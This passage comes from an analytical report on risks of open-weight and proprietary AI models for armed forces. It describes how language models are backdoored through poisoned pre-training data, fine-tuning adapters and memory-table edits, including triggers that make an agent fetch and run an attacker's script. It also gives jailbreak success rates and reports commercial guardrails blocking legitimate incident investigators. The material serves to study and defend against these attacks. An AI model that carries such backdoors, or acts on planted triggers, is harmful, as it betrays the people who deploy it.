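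He did admit that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, a mistake unrelated to the quarrel. Open weights alone would not have solved this, because the government can exclude an open-weight model's supplier under the same statutes. A second model, already approved and connected, would have helped more. Even with several large American companies competing to replace Claude, the move took at least six months.

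### Losing access to a hosted model

Three months after the designation, US government action also interrupted service to Anthropic's ordinary customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Silicon Sands News, a newsletter for technology investors. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June but kept the power to reimpose it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 18 days offline. This account is second-hand and leaves unclear whether the order exempted any government users.

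The suspension weakens the idea that a responsible owner guarantees supply. Nothing was wrong with the models, and Anthropic had not chosen to withdraw them. A copy installed the way Claude Gov is would presumably have kept working, because Anthropic cannot shut it down. An allied defence ministry using the hosted service would have been worse off, because nearly all its staff are foreign nationals under American law. For that ministry, an American proprietary model is foreign, and the American government can cut off access to it.

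Downloaded weights avoid that danger. Chinese regulators have discussed limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report summarised by Silicon Sands News. Such limits could deny a foreign user the next version but could not remove files the user already has.

A model owner's safety rules can also interrupt work. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes how this happened when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the investigators had to give a model the attackers' commands and malicious code. The commercial models' guardrails blocked these requests because they could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. The team then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of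 the usual days.

In this case, a foreign model that Hugging Face controlled was more useful than domestic models it did not control. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, the evidence did not have to pass through servers in China. The task also suited a model that might not be trustworthy, because investigators could check its reconstruction against the log. A commander reading a summary of field reports may not have time to check it against the originals.

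The case is weaker evidence against proprietary models in general. Hugging Face had tried ordinary commercial services, and a model's owner can set different rules for customers it has vetted. The terms for Claude Gov, for example, allowed offensive cyber operations. Ondrejka himself wants verified defenders to get full-strength commercial tools, with every action logged, and wants the US government to fund American open models for classified and disconnected networks. He concedes that a dishonest insider would use a self-hosted model with its safety features turned off. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes.

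### What the evidence about Chinese models shows

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) treats this duty as a reason for caution about every Chinese developer. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser, points to two ways it could matter.

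A model's developer can collect the queries sent to its online service. When an American company builds its product on DeepSeek's service, each request sends the question and its background material to servers in China. A single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can hold up to 100,000 words. A military that runs the weights on an isolated network prevents this collection, whatever Chinese law requires of the developer.

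The other is the training of the model before release, which isolation cannot undo. Chinese law gives officials the power, in principle, to order a company to plant a backdoor, though nobody has shown publicly that Beijing has used it on the country's open-weight models. Silicon Sands News found no public evidence of a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. That is some reassurance about crude tampering, but much less about a backdoor with an obscure trigger.

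Public tests have found plenty of more ordinary weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, gave DeepSeek's R1 model overtly malicious requests, phrased with common tricks for getting past refusals. Fedasiuk reports that R1 complied with 94% of them, while comparable American models complied with 8%. In a separate test, Cisco got harmful answers from R1 every time.

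These numbers measure how well a model resists a user who wants to misuse it, not how well it serves an honest user or whether anyone has sabotaged it. A staff officer who asks for a summary of supply reports has little reason to trick the model, and armed forces often want fewer refusals. The Pentagon cited Claude's refusals as a risk, and Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because it would handle attack code. Weak refusals matter more where a dishonest insider might use the model, or where the model can act on hostile text it reads. The results are for R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Mindgard tricked Kimi 2.6, which suggests that the weakness persists in at least one later Chinese model, but a single success does not show how often such attacks work.

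Political bias is a different fault. Beijing requires Chinese models to censor answers that it considers a threat to "social stability", so an analyst who asks such a model about Taiwan or Tibet might get a slanted or incomplete answer even if the prompt contains no trigger. The developer may not have had any military target in mind. An analyst who knows about the bias can look for it by asking several models the same question.

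Bias and poor security can also occur together. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws up to 50% more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing treats as sensitive. To a user, this looks much like a backdoor, since certain words trigger harmful behaviour. But it could be an accident, because training a model to avoid a subject may also lower the quality of unrelated work that mentions it. The pattern alone does not show which explanation is right. A military would have to keep the code out of its systems either way, but it would need evidence of intent to call the flaws sabotage.

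### Foreign models inside domestic products

A contractor can build an American product on a Chinese model by downloading a base model such as Alibaba's Qwen, fine-tuning it on military documents, compressing it to fit a laptop and selling the result under a new name. The contractor may be honest and the fine-tuning data clean, but most of what the model learned still comes from Alibaba's pre-training. In some products the contractor's contribution is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. Silicon Sands News gives the example of a 10-megabyte adapter changing the behaviour of a model with 70 billion weights.

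Such products are common outside defence. By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, according to a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the newsletter cites. The count does not show how many reached a military supplier. American alternatives exist. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, is built on an OpenAI model.

Rules that exclude models by country or supplier are harder to apply to derived models, because officials need to know which base model a renamed product is built on. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. In April 2026 Congress was also considering bills that would extend restrictions on Chinese AI across federal agencies, and Virginia, Texas and New York had their own bans, according to Fedasiuk. The two statutes used against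 Anthropic also let the Secretary of War exclude particular suppliers. Congress wrote one of them, § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack.

Fedasiuk accepts some bans on government use as a "sensible initial response". He opposes a general ban on Chinese models because copies are available from dozens of sites, users can reach the hosted versions through intermediaries, and a ban would also cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no link to Chinese intelligence. He would instead require companies to disclose where their users' data goes, and let customers who need to know find out where a base model was trained. He would also require models sold through American cloud companies to pass minimum safety tests. For federal contractors, he would forbid any model that processes data on servers within reach of a hostile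 state.

His argument about enforcement is strongest for the economy as a whole. A defence ministry decides what enters its own networks and can write conditions into contracts, so it could enforce a ban more easily than the US government could on start-ups. The ministry would have to give up some capable models, because, as Ondrejka notes, the best free ones increasingly come from China.

Standards can also miss sabotage. The jailbreak tests that Fedasiuk suggests would exclude a model like R1 for its weak refusals, but a sabotaged model with strong refusals could pass. He concedes that no certificate can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor. A rule about origin at least removes one government's opportunity to order a backdoor, though it doesn't protect against a domestic insider or a stranger who plants text on the web. For classified work, a ministry could reasonably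 exclude base models from hostile states and still require every remaining supplier to document which models its own was built from and submit it for testing.

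## How training data gets poisoned, and whether openness adds to the exposure

A ministry that refuses all models from hostile states can still end up with one trained on text those states planted, because developers everywhere train on the public web. The risk depends on how many planted examples it takes to change a model's behaviour and how easily an attacker can get them into the training data.

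### How a few examples create a backdoor

During pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on each token, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.1% adds about 6.9. Because training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, text the model predicts poorly generally changes them more than text it already predicts well.

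In one kind of poisoned document, ordinary prose leads up to a trigger and random tokens follow it. The model at first gives most of its probability to more prose, so its loss on the random tokens is high. It cannot learn to predict random tokens, but it can lower its loss by spreading its probability across its whole vocabulary after the trigger. A model trained this way writes gibberish after the trigger. The brigade's summariser would learn its response to "amber ferry" in the same way.

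Clean data does little to undo poisoning if the trigger is rare. Even billions of clean documents won't train the model to produce normal text after the trigger if none of them contains it. Models also tend to learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, according to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which proposes a way to filter poisoned data. This is probably because a fixed link between a trigger and a response is simpler than most patterns in language.

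Clean examples can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on small sets of poisoned examples sometimes failed to learn the backdoor. The backdoor became reliable when the researchers mixed the same poisoned examples with clean ones that had the same task and format. If every example is poisoned, the data does not show whether the bad behaviour depends on the trigger or on something else the examples share. Clean examples without the trigger remove the ambiguity. A reviewer who judges each example separately can therefore underestimate how the whole set will affect the model.

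The model's ordinary performance barely changes because so little of the data is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) writes the training loss as (1 − ε) times the loss on clean data plus ε times the loss on poisoned data, where ε is the poisoned share. In a simple, smooth model, the poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε. But the clean loss is flat around its lowest point, so a small shift raises it only in proportion to ε², and a tenth as much poison raises it a hundredth as much.

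Real language models did not follow this rule exactly. When Halder and colleagues trained small models similar to OLMo, the damage followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, but the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. They did not plant a backdoor, and they corrupted a larger share of the data than one needs, so their results apply only to general quality.

Researchers usually judge a backdoor by three rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that get a normal response, and near-trigger accuracy is the same measure for prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger, such as "amber tanker". An attacker wants all three to be high. A tester who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, and a model with a well-made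 backdoor scores about as well on that as one without a backdoor.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

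The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, and they ran each three times, for 72 models in all.

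Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested each model on 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for coherent prose and high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

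A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to succeed at any model size. With 250, it succeeded at all four sizes, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text. The larger models acquired the backdoor at about the same stage of training as the smaller ones, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

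The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held about 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, although the poisoned share was almost 22 times smaller. The last two columns of the table show how many documents of the same length an attacker would need if success depended on the poisoned share of the training data rather than the number of poisoned documents.

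| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant 0.0035% | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 154,800 |

Collecting more clean text makes poisoning harder only if an attacker has to poison a certain percentage of the training data. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, the extra text doesn't protect the model, and collecting it from more places gives attackers more chances to plant those documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

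They then tested a backdoor that made Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Each example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

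The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, and Beam has almost 40 times as many. The same 250 documents would supply about one in 57 million of Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. Some later accounts overstate the findings. ExecutiveGov, a trade site that covers the US government, writes that attackers need only post 250 documents online to backdoor a model "of any size".

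Gibberish is also easy to plant and easy to notice. A commander would recognise a page of random characters as a fault but could easily miss that a summary had left out one enemy unit. That omission requires the model to interpret the report and leave out the right part. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant faulty code or disable safeguards than to cause gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the study makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

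Souly and colleagues measured their main results before post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, they further trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell to almost zero on Pythia and below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test may make backdoors look easier to remove than they would be in practice, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer that does not suspect its model omits enemy units has no reason to write examples that correct the omission.

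### Experiments since the study

The papers that followed in 2026 mostly support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data, but they cast doubt on 250 as a general rule. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentCall* that the number also decided the outcome when they fine-tuned a model to use software tools, but that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

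Adding clean data sometimes weakens an attack. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that, in one set of fine-tuning experiments, doubling the clean data reduced the attack success rate to zero when the model processed all its examples before each adjustment. Part of the attack survived when the model processed them in small batches, as large models do in practice. These datasets started with only 100 or 200 clean examples. Together with Clarke and colleagues' results, this suggests that the effect of clean data depends on what it contains and how the model trains on it, so a developer cannot count on clean data to dilute the poison.

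The evidence on whether a backdoor survives post-training is mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that turned requests into computer commands and learned to insert an attacker's command when a trigger was present. Poison made up 0.1% of their pre-training data, and they then went through three stages of clean post-training. With the more effective of two kinds of poison, the backdoor survived all three stages in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, and it was stronger in larger models. Without the trigger, the models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models. This is the strongest evidence here that a harmful backdoor can last from pre-training to the finished model, but the poisoned share was more than 600 times the share in the largest 250-document run.

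Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found nearly the opposite effect of size. They poisoned models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to favour one option over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning cut that gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

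The two papers' results do not directly contradict each other, because the planted behaviours and the post-training were different. Fine-tuning may change how a model answers everyday questions without affecting its response to a rare trigger. A constant preference is also easier for a tester to find, because any question on the subject can reveal it.

Graf and colleagues also show that a small amount of poison can shift a raw model's opinions. In their lowest setting, 0.001% of the largest model's data was poison, or about 520,000 tokens by their description of the training. That is close to the total in the 250-document attack. The poison moved the model's preference by 11 percentage points before fine-tuning and by about two afterwards.

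None of these papers repeats the 250-document experiment on a larger model. The original finding holds for the model sizes tested, but applying it to the models that militaries now buy is still an extrapolation.

### Ways into the training data

A document posted online can enter a training set only after a crawler, the program that collects web pages, visits the page. Other software must then extract the text, and the developer's filters must keep it.

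Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could avoid some of this uncertainty by targeting known sources. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put up different pictures. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), citing earlier work, says an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

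Attackers could poison Wikipedia in a similar way. Many developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopaedia, so a false edit made just before a copy is taken can stay in the data even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That work showed that such attacks were practical, but it is not evidence that an enemy has carried one out.

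Most training text comes from less prominent pages. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind recent OLMo models. Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could reach ordinary websites through their comment sections. They multiplied the chances of success at each step:

- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they examined had comments.
- The extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted.
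- 5.5% of the pages with extracted comments passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The result is about 0.13%. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to poison 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting software. The estimate includes attempts on pages that have no comment section, so an attacker who chose pages carefully would need fewer attempts. The researchers inserted their comments into saved copies of pages and tested posting only on their own machines, so they did not measure how well real sites block automated posts.

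This estimate is hard to combine with the 250-document result because the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of gibberish. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. A false claim in normal prose is therefore more likely to reach the model than the gibberish used in the best-known study.

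Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report one attack on a working commercial model. They say a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Their source is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is right, one person with no access to the company poisoned a widely used open-weight model.

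Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people, but each of them has more influence. Developers pay contractors to write model answers and to choose the better of two responses. Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate these contractors, but add that researchers have studied its practicality less than that of web poisoning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows what a dishonest contractor might achieve. In its experiments, researchers added a trigger and a harmful answer to 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The finished models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger and almost none without it. The paper also examines attacks in which raters reverse their choice between two responses whenever the trigger appears.

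Users can also influence a model if its developer trains on their conversations or ratings. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot whose conversations with the public rapidly changed its behaviour in 2016. A developer that collects feedback first and trains on it later has time to filter it, but coordinated users could still submit many plausible ratings. An open-weight developer receives no conversations or ratings from people who run the model privately.

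An insider at the developer can add files to the training data or weaken a filter, without relying on a crawler to find the right page. Banerjee and Aarne also consider outsiders who steal an employee's access. In their invented scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers trick engineers at a leading AI company into giving up their passwords and study how its data filters work. They then fill public code repositories with text that will pass those filters. The resulting model writes subtle security flaws when it recognises American software, and the company takes nine months to notice. The attack combines inside knowledge with public data, and it would work whether or not the company published its weights.

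### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is the best-known suspected case of a state's supporters trying to influence AI models through the open web. Hershkovitz says the network is linked to Russia and has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that described a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network.

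Analysts disagree about whether the network has reached training data or only search results. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a model can cite a page it did not learn from in training. The citations therefore show that the network reached search results, but the evidence that it also reached training data is less direct. Its material appears in places where developers are known to collect data, and the poisoning experiments suggest that a model can learn from a small amount of text. Hershkovitz writes that the content "may" enter training data or surface through retrieval.

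Researchers could investigate by asking a chatbot the same questions with its search function turned off. If it repeated the network's claims, it would have learned them in training, though possibly from another outlet that published the same story. With a fully open model, researchers could also look for the network's pages in the training data. The answer matters to a military that runs models on isolated computers, because those models can't pick up propaganda from search results but would still carry any they learned in training.

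Either way, the network seems intended to spread its version of events to as many users as possible, which suggests a constant bias rather than a hidden trigger.

### Whether openness adds to the exposure

Publishing a model's weights does not make the data it was trained on easier to poison, because the weights are published only after training is done. Exposure before release depends mostly on where the developer gets its data, whom it employs and how well it checks both. Khlaaf and colleagues, who regard openness as the wrong dividing line, have the stronger argument on this point.

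Open and proprietary developers both train their models on text from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public collection of training data, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Proprietary developers do not usually publish such figures, but Anthropic says that models like Claude learn from enormous amounts of public text, including personal websites and blogs.

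A wealthy proprietary developer may filter this text more strictly, but outsiders can't confirm it. Graf and colleagues could estimate how many planted comments get through because Ai2, OLMo's developer, publishes its filters. They warn that other companies' filters may give different results, so the number could be much lower for a proprietary model, or higher. Strict filters may also test for the wrong thing. OLMo's filters test whether text is well formed and useful, and they passed planted comments almost as often as genuine ones (5.5% against 7.2%).

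Publishing the training data and filters lets an attacker see which websites the developer used last time and run a planned text through the filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues raise this danger for fully open models but say that nobody has yet analysed how much this would help an attacker. Someone attacking a proprietary developer's model would have to guess this information or steal it, as the spies do in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. The danger does not apply in the same way to most open-weight models, because their developers keep much of the training process private.

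Open weights might help an attacker plan a second attempt. He could download the finished model and check privately whether his trigger works, then plant better examples for the next version. But he could also test a proprietary chatbot by typing in the trigger. The developer might keep a record of that test, but it would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary prompts.

Secrecy hinders outside attackers, but it also helps insiders. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose his examples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. With a proprietary model, only the developer can make that inspection, unless a customer negotiates access. If the insider works on the inspection team, nobody else can catch him. An open-weight developer that keeps its data private has the same weakness, although outsiders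 can at least study its weights. A fully open developer also lets outsiders examine the data, though that doesn't guarantee they would find the poisoned examples.

None of the studies described here directly compares developers of open and proprietary models. Souly and colleagues came closest when they fine-tuned both Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Both models learned the backdoor, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples.

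That difference is weak evidence that proprietary models are safer. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works, so the researchers could not determine the cause. The models may differ in size, and OpenAI's service may adjust fewer weights or adjust them in smaller steps. In a related test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a higher step-size setting cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The researchers also supplied all the fine-tuning data, so their test measures how readily each model learns from poisoned data but not how likely its developer is to let such data in.

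## What downstream users can change in a released model

Clean training data protects a military only if the model it runs is the one the developer trained. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify the model. "Downstream manipulation" covers three activities, which involve different people and have different victims.

| Activity | Who does it | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a copy: adding hidden behaviour to a model and passing it on | A hostile state, a criminal or a dishonest supplier | The military that runs the copy |
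| Removing safeguards: making a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse | The person who wants the answers | Mostly third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack |
| Practising on an identical copy: searching a downloaded model for inputs that fool it | An enemy who knows which model a military uses | The military, although nobody has touched its files |

A ministry can catch much of the tampering by checking its model files, but those checks can't stop an enemy from practising attacks on its own downloaded copy of the model.

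### How a tampered copy reaches a military

Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to add a backdoor. The attacker controls the whole dataset, unlike someone who plants text on the web, and can test the result and retrain until the backdoor works. An attacker who trains an adapter can merge it into the weights, and the resulting files look like any other version of the model.

A downstream user can also edit the weights directly. Synacktiv, a French security company, describes an attacker who downloads a model and changes just enough of it to add one rule, "when you see trigger X, do Y", without disturbing anything else. The company calls fine-tuning a blunt and expensive way to do this, although recent experiments suggest that cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

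Merging and compression can also introduce faults. Developers merge models by combining their weights, often by averaging them, so the merged model can inherit a fault from one of the originals. Compression rounds each weight to a less precise number so that the model can run on a smaller computer. In 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved well at full precision but badly after standard compression. This matters to armed forces that want to run models on laptops, because testing only the full-precision version could miss faults in the compressed version they deploy.

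An attacker then has to get the altered model to a victim. In *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration, the French start-up Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a published editing technique to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name that left the "h" out of EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer who relied on the benchmark would not have noticed the change. Anyone who asked about the moon landing could have found the false answer, because it needed no trigger.

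A contractor can deliver a tampered copy of a model without knowing it. Under pressure to improve its product, it might adopt whichever version scores best. Casper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries. They think a single person is more likely to introduce a backdoor in such a supply chain, and that it will be harder to decide who is responsible for the harm.

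### Experiments with tampered copies

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well such tampering works, though some provide much stronger evidence than others.

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes how the company modified Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, by training an adapter on 625 examples of an assistant using software tools. In 125 of them, the user's message ended with a trigger phrase, and the assistant issued a command that fetched and ran the attacker's script instead of taking the correct action. ProjectDiscovery then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which runs commands on the user's computer.

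The model issued the attacker's command on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger and chose the right tool on all 50 that did not. In a live run, the script sent the project's passwords to the researchers. Training this version took about two and a half hours and cost about $8, and the whole research project cost less than $50.

Fifty clean prompts are too few to show that the backdoor stays hidden in long use. A model that misfired on 5.8% of ordinary prompts would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 50. If the brigade's summariser handled 100 reports a day, even a 1% misfire rate would produce about one strange summary a day, which somebody would probably investigate.

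ProjectDiscovery also says its results fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the results are weak support for it. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights learned the backdoor from 15 poisoned examples in 1,500, with success rates between 75% and 98% over three runs, while the larger model needed 125. The larger model also had a harder task, with eleven tools to choose from instead of two, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of model size and task difficulty.

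The altered weights contained only a web address, and whoever controlled that address could replace the script months after the model entered service. The download would fail on a network with no internet connection, so to attack a classified system, a saboteur would have to train the whole behaviour into the weights, such as leaving an enemy unit out of a summary.

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) placed a backdoor in a part of the model that a buyer might not think to check. Some new open-weight models store part of what they have learned in a large memory table. Short runs of words in the input determine which rows the model retrieves, and a gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the calculation. The table is a convenient place to attach a trigger because the same words always retrieve the same rows.

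The researchers trained only the memory components, using pairs of inputs that were identical except for the trigger. In outline, they minimised

L = a·L_attack + b·L_clean + c·D + a penalty on the size of the changes,

where L_attack is the error in producing the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, L_clean is the error on the ordinary input, and D measures how far the altered model's predictions on ordinary input have moved from the original's. The numbers a, b and c set the balance between them. Minimising L therefore trains the model to misbehave on cue and to stay close to the original the rest of the time.

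The researchers first tried this on a purpose-built model with 14.2 million weights that chose among five tools. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time, the false activation rate was 0.1%, and ordinary accuracy was 99.6%. When they restored the original memory values or closed the gates, the trigger's success rate fell to 0.32% or less, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the memory.

They then moved to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights that Alibaba released in August 2026. They altered 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the total, all in the components that pass retrieved values to the rest of the model. They left the memory table itself alone. The planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests:

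| Test set | Original model, with trigger | Altered model, without trigger | Altered model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (115 requests) | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| AdvBench (50 requests) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |

The attack was much less reliable on the large model than on the small one. A saboteur who needs one particular summary to go wrong might not accept a failure rate near one half. But the altered model would be hard to tell from the original in ordinary use. It answered 84 of 100 harmless factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

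In both *BadEngram* and ProjectDiscovery's attack, the trigger was a fixed string that nobody would type by accident. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a very small Qwen model that tried to steal credentials when a user typed "summarize today's meetings", though it gives no success rates. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports planting the same backdoor in five open models, with one small fine-tune each, and using a concept as the trigger instead of a phrase. AISLE found concepts harder to train, because the model may respond to the wrong cue. But an attacker who used a concept wouldn't have to get a special phrase like "amber ferry" into a report. For example, the brigade's summariser could be trained to misbehave whenever a report described a river crossing.

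The experiment closest to a defence task is the least informative. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical team that protects critical infrastructure and uses an open-weight model to sort security alerts. The team switches to a fine-tuned version because it scores better on a benchmark, unaware that someone has trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

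To test this, they wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, and added 100 malicious alerts about Alice labelled "benign". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on 90% of this mixture, used the rest for validation, and tested the models on another 100 malicious alerts about Alice.

| Version | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Qwen |
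|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the attack created a "perfect, reliable backdoor", but their results could also mean that the poisoned models called every alert benign. Most of the alerts were benign, so a model that did this would score above 80% while dismissing every alert, including Alice's. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7% and the untuned Qwen scored 17.3%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the untuned Qwen called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. The paper does not report how often the poisoned models caught malicious alerts about other users, which would show which explanation is correct. The warning about choosing a model by its benchmark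 score is reasonable, but ProjectDiscovery's experiment supports it better.

Researchers made all of these copies as demonstrations. The experiments show that tampering takes few resources and can go undetected in ordinary testing, but not how many tampered copies are in circulation or whether any has reached an armed force.

### Malicious code in model files

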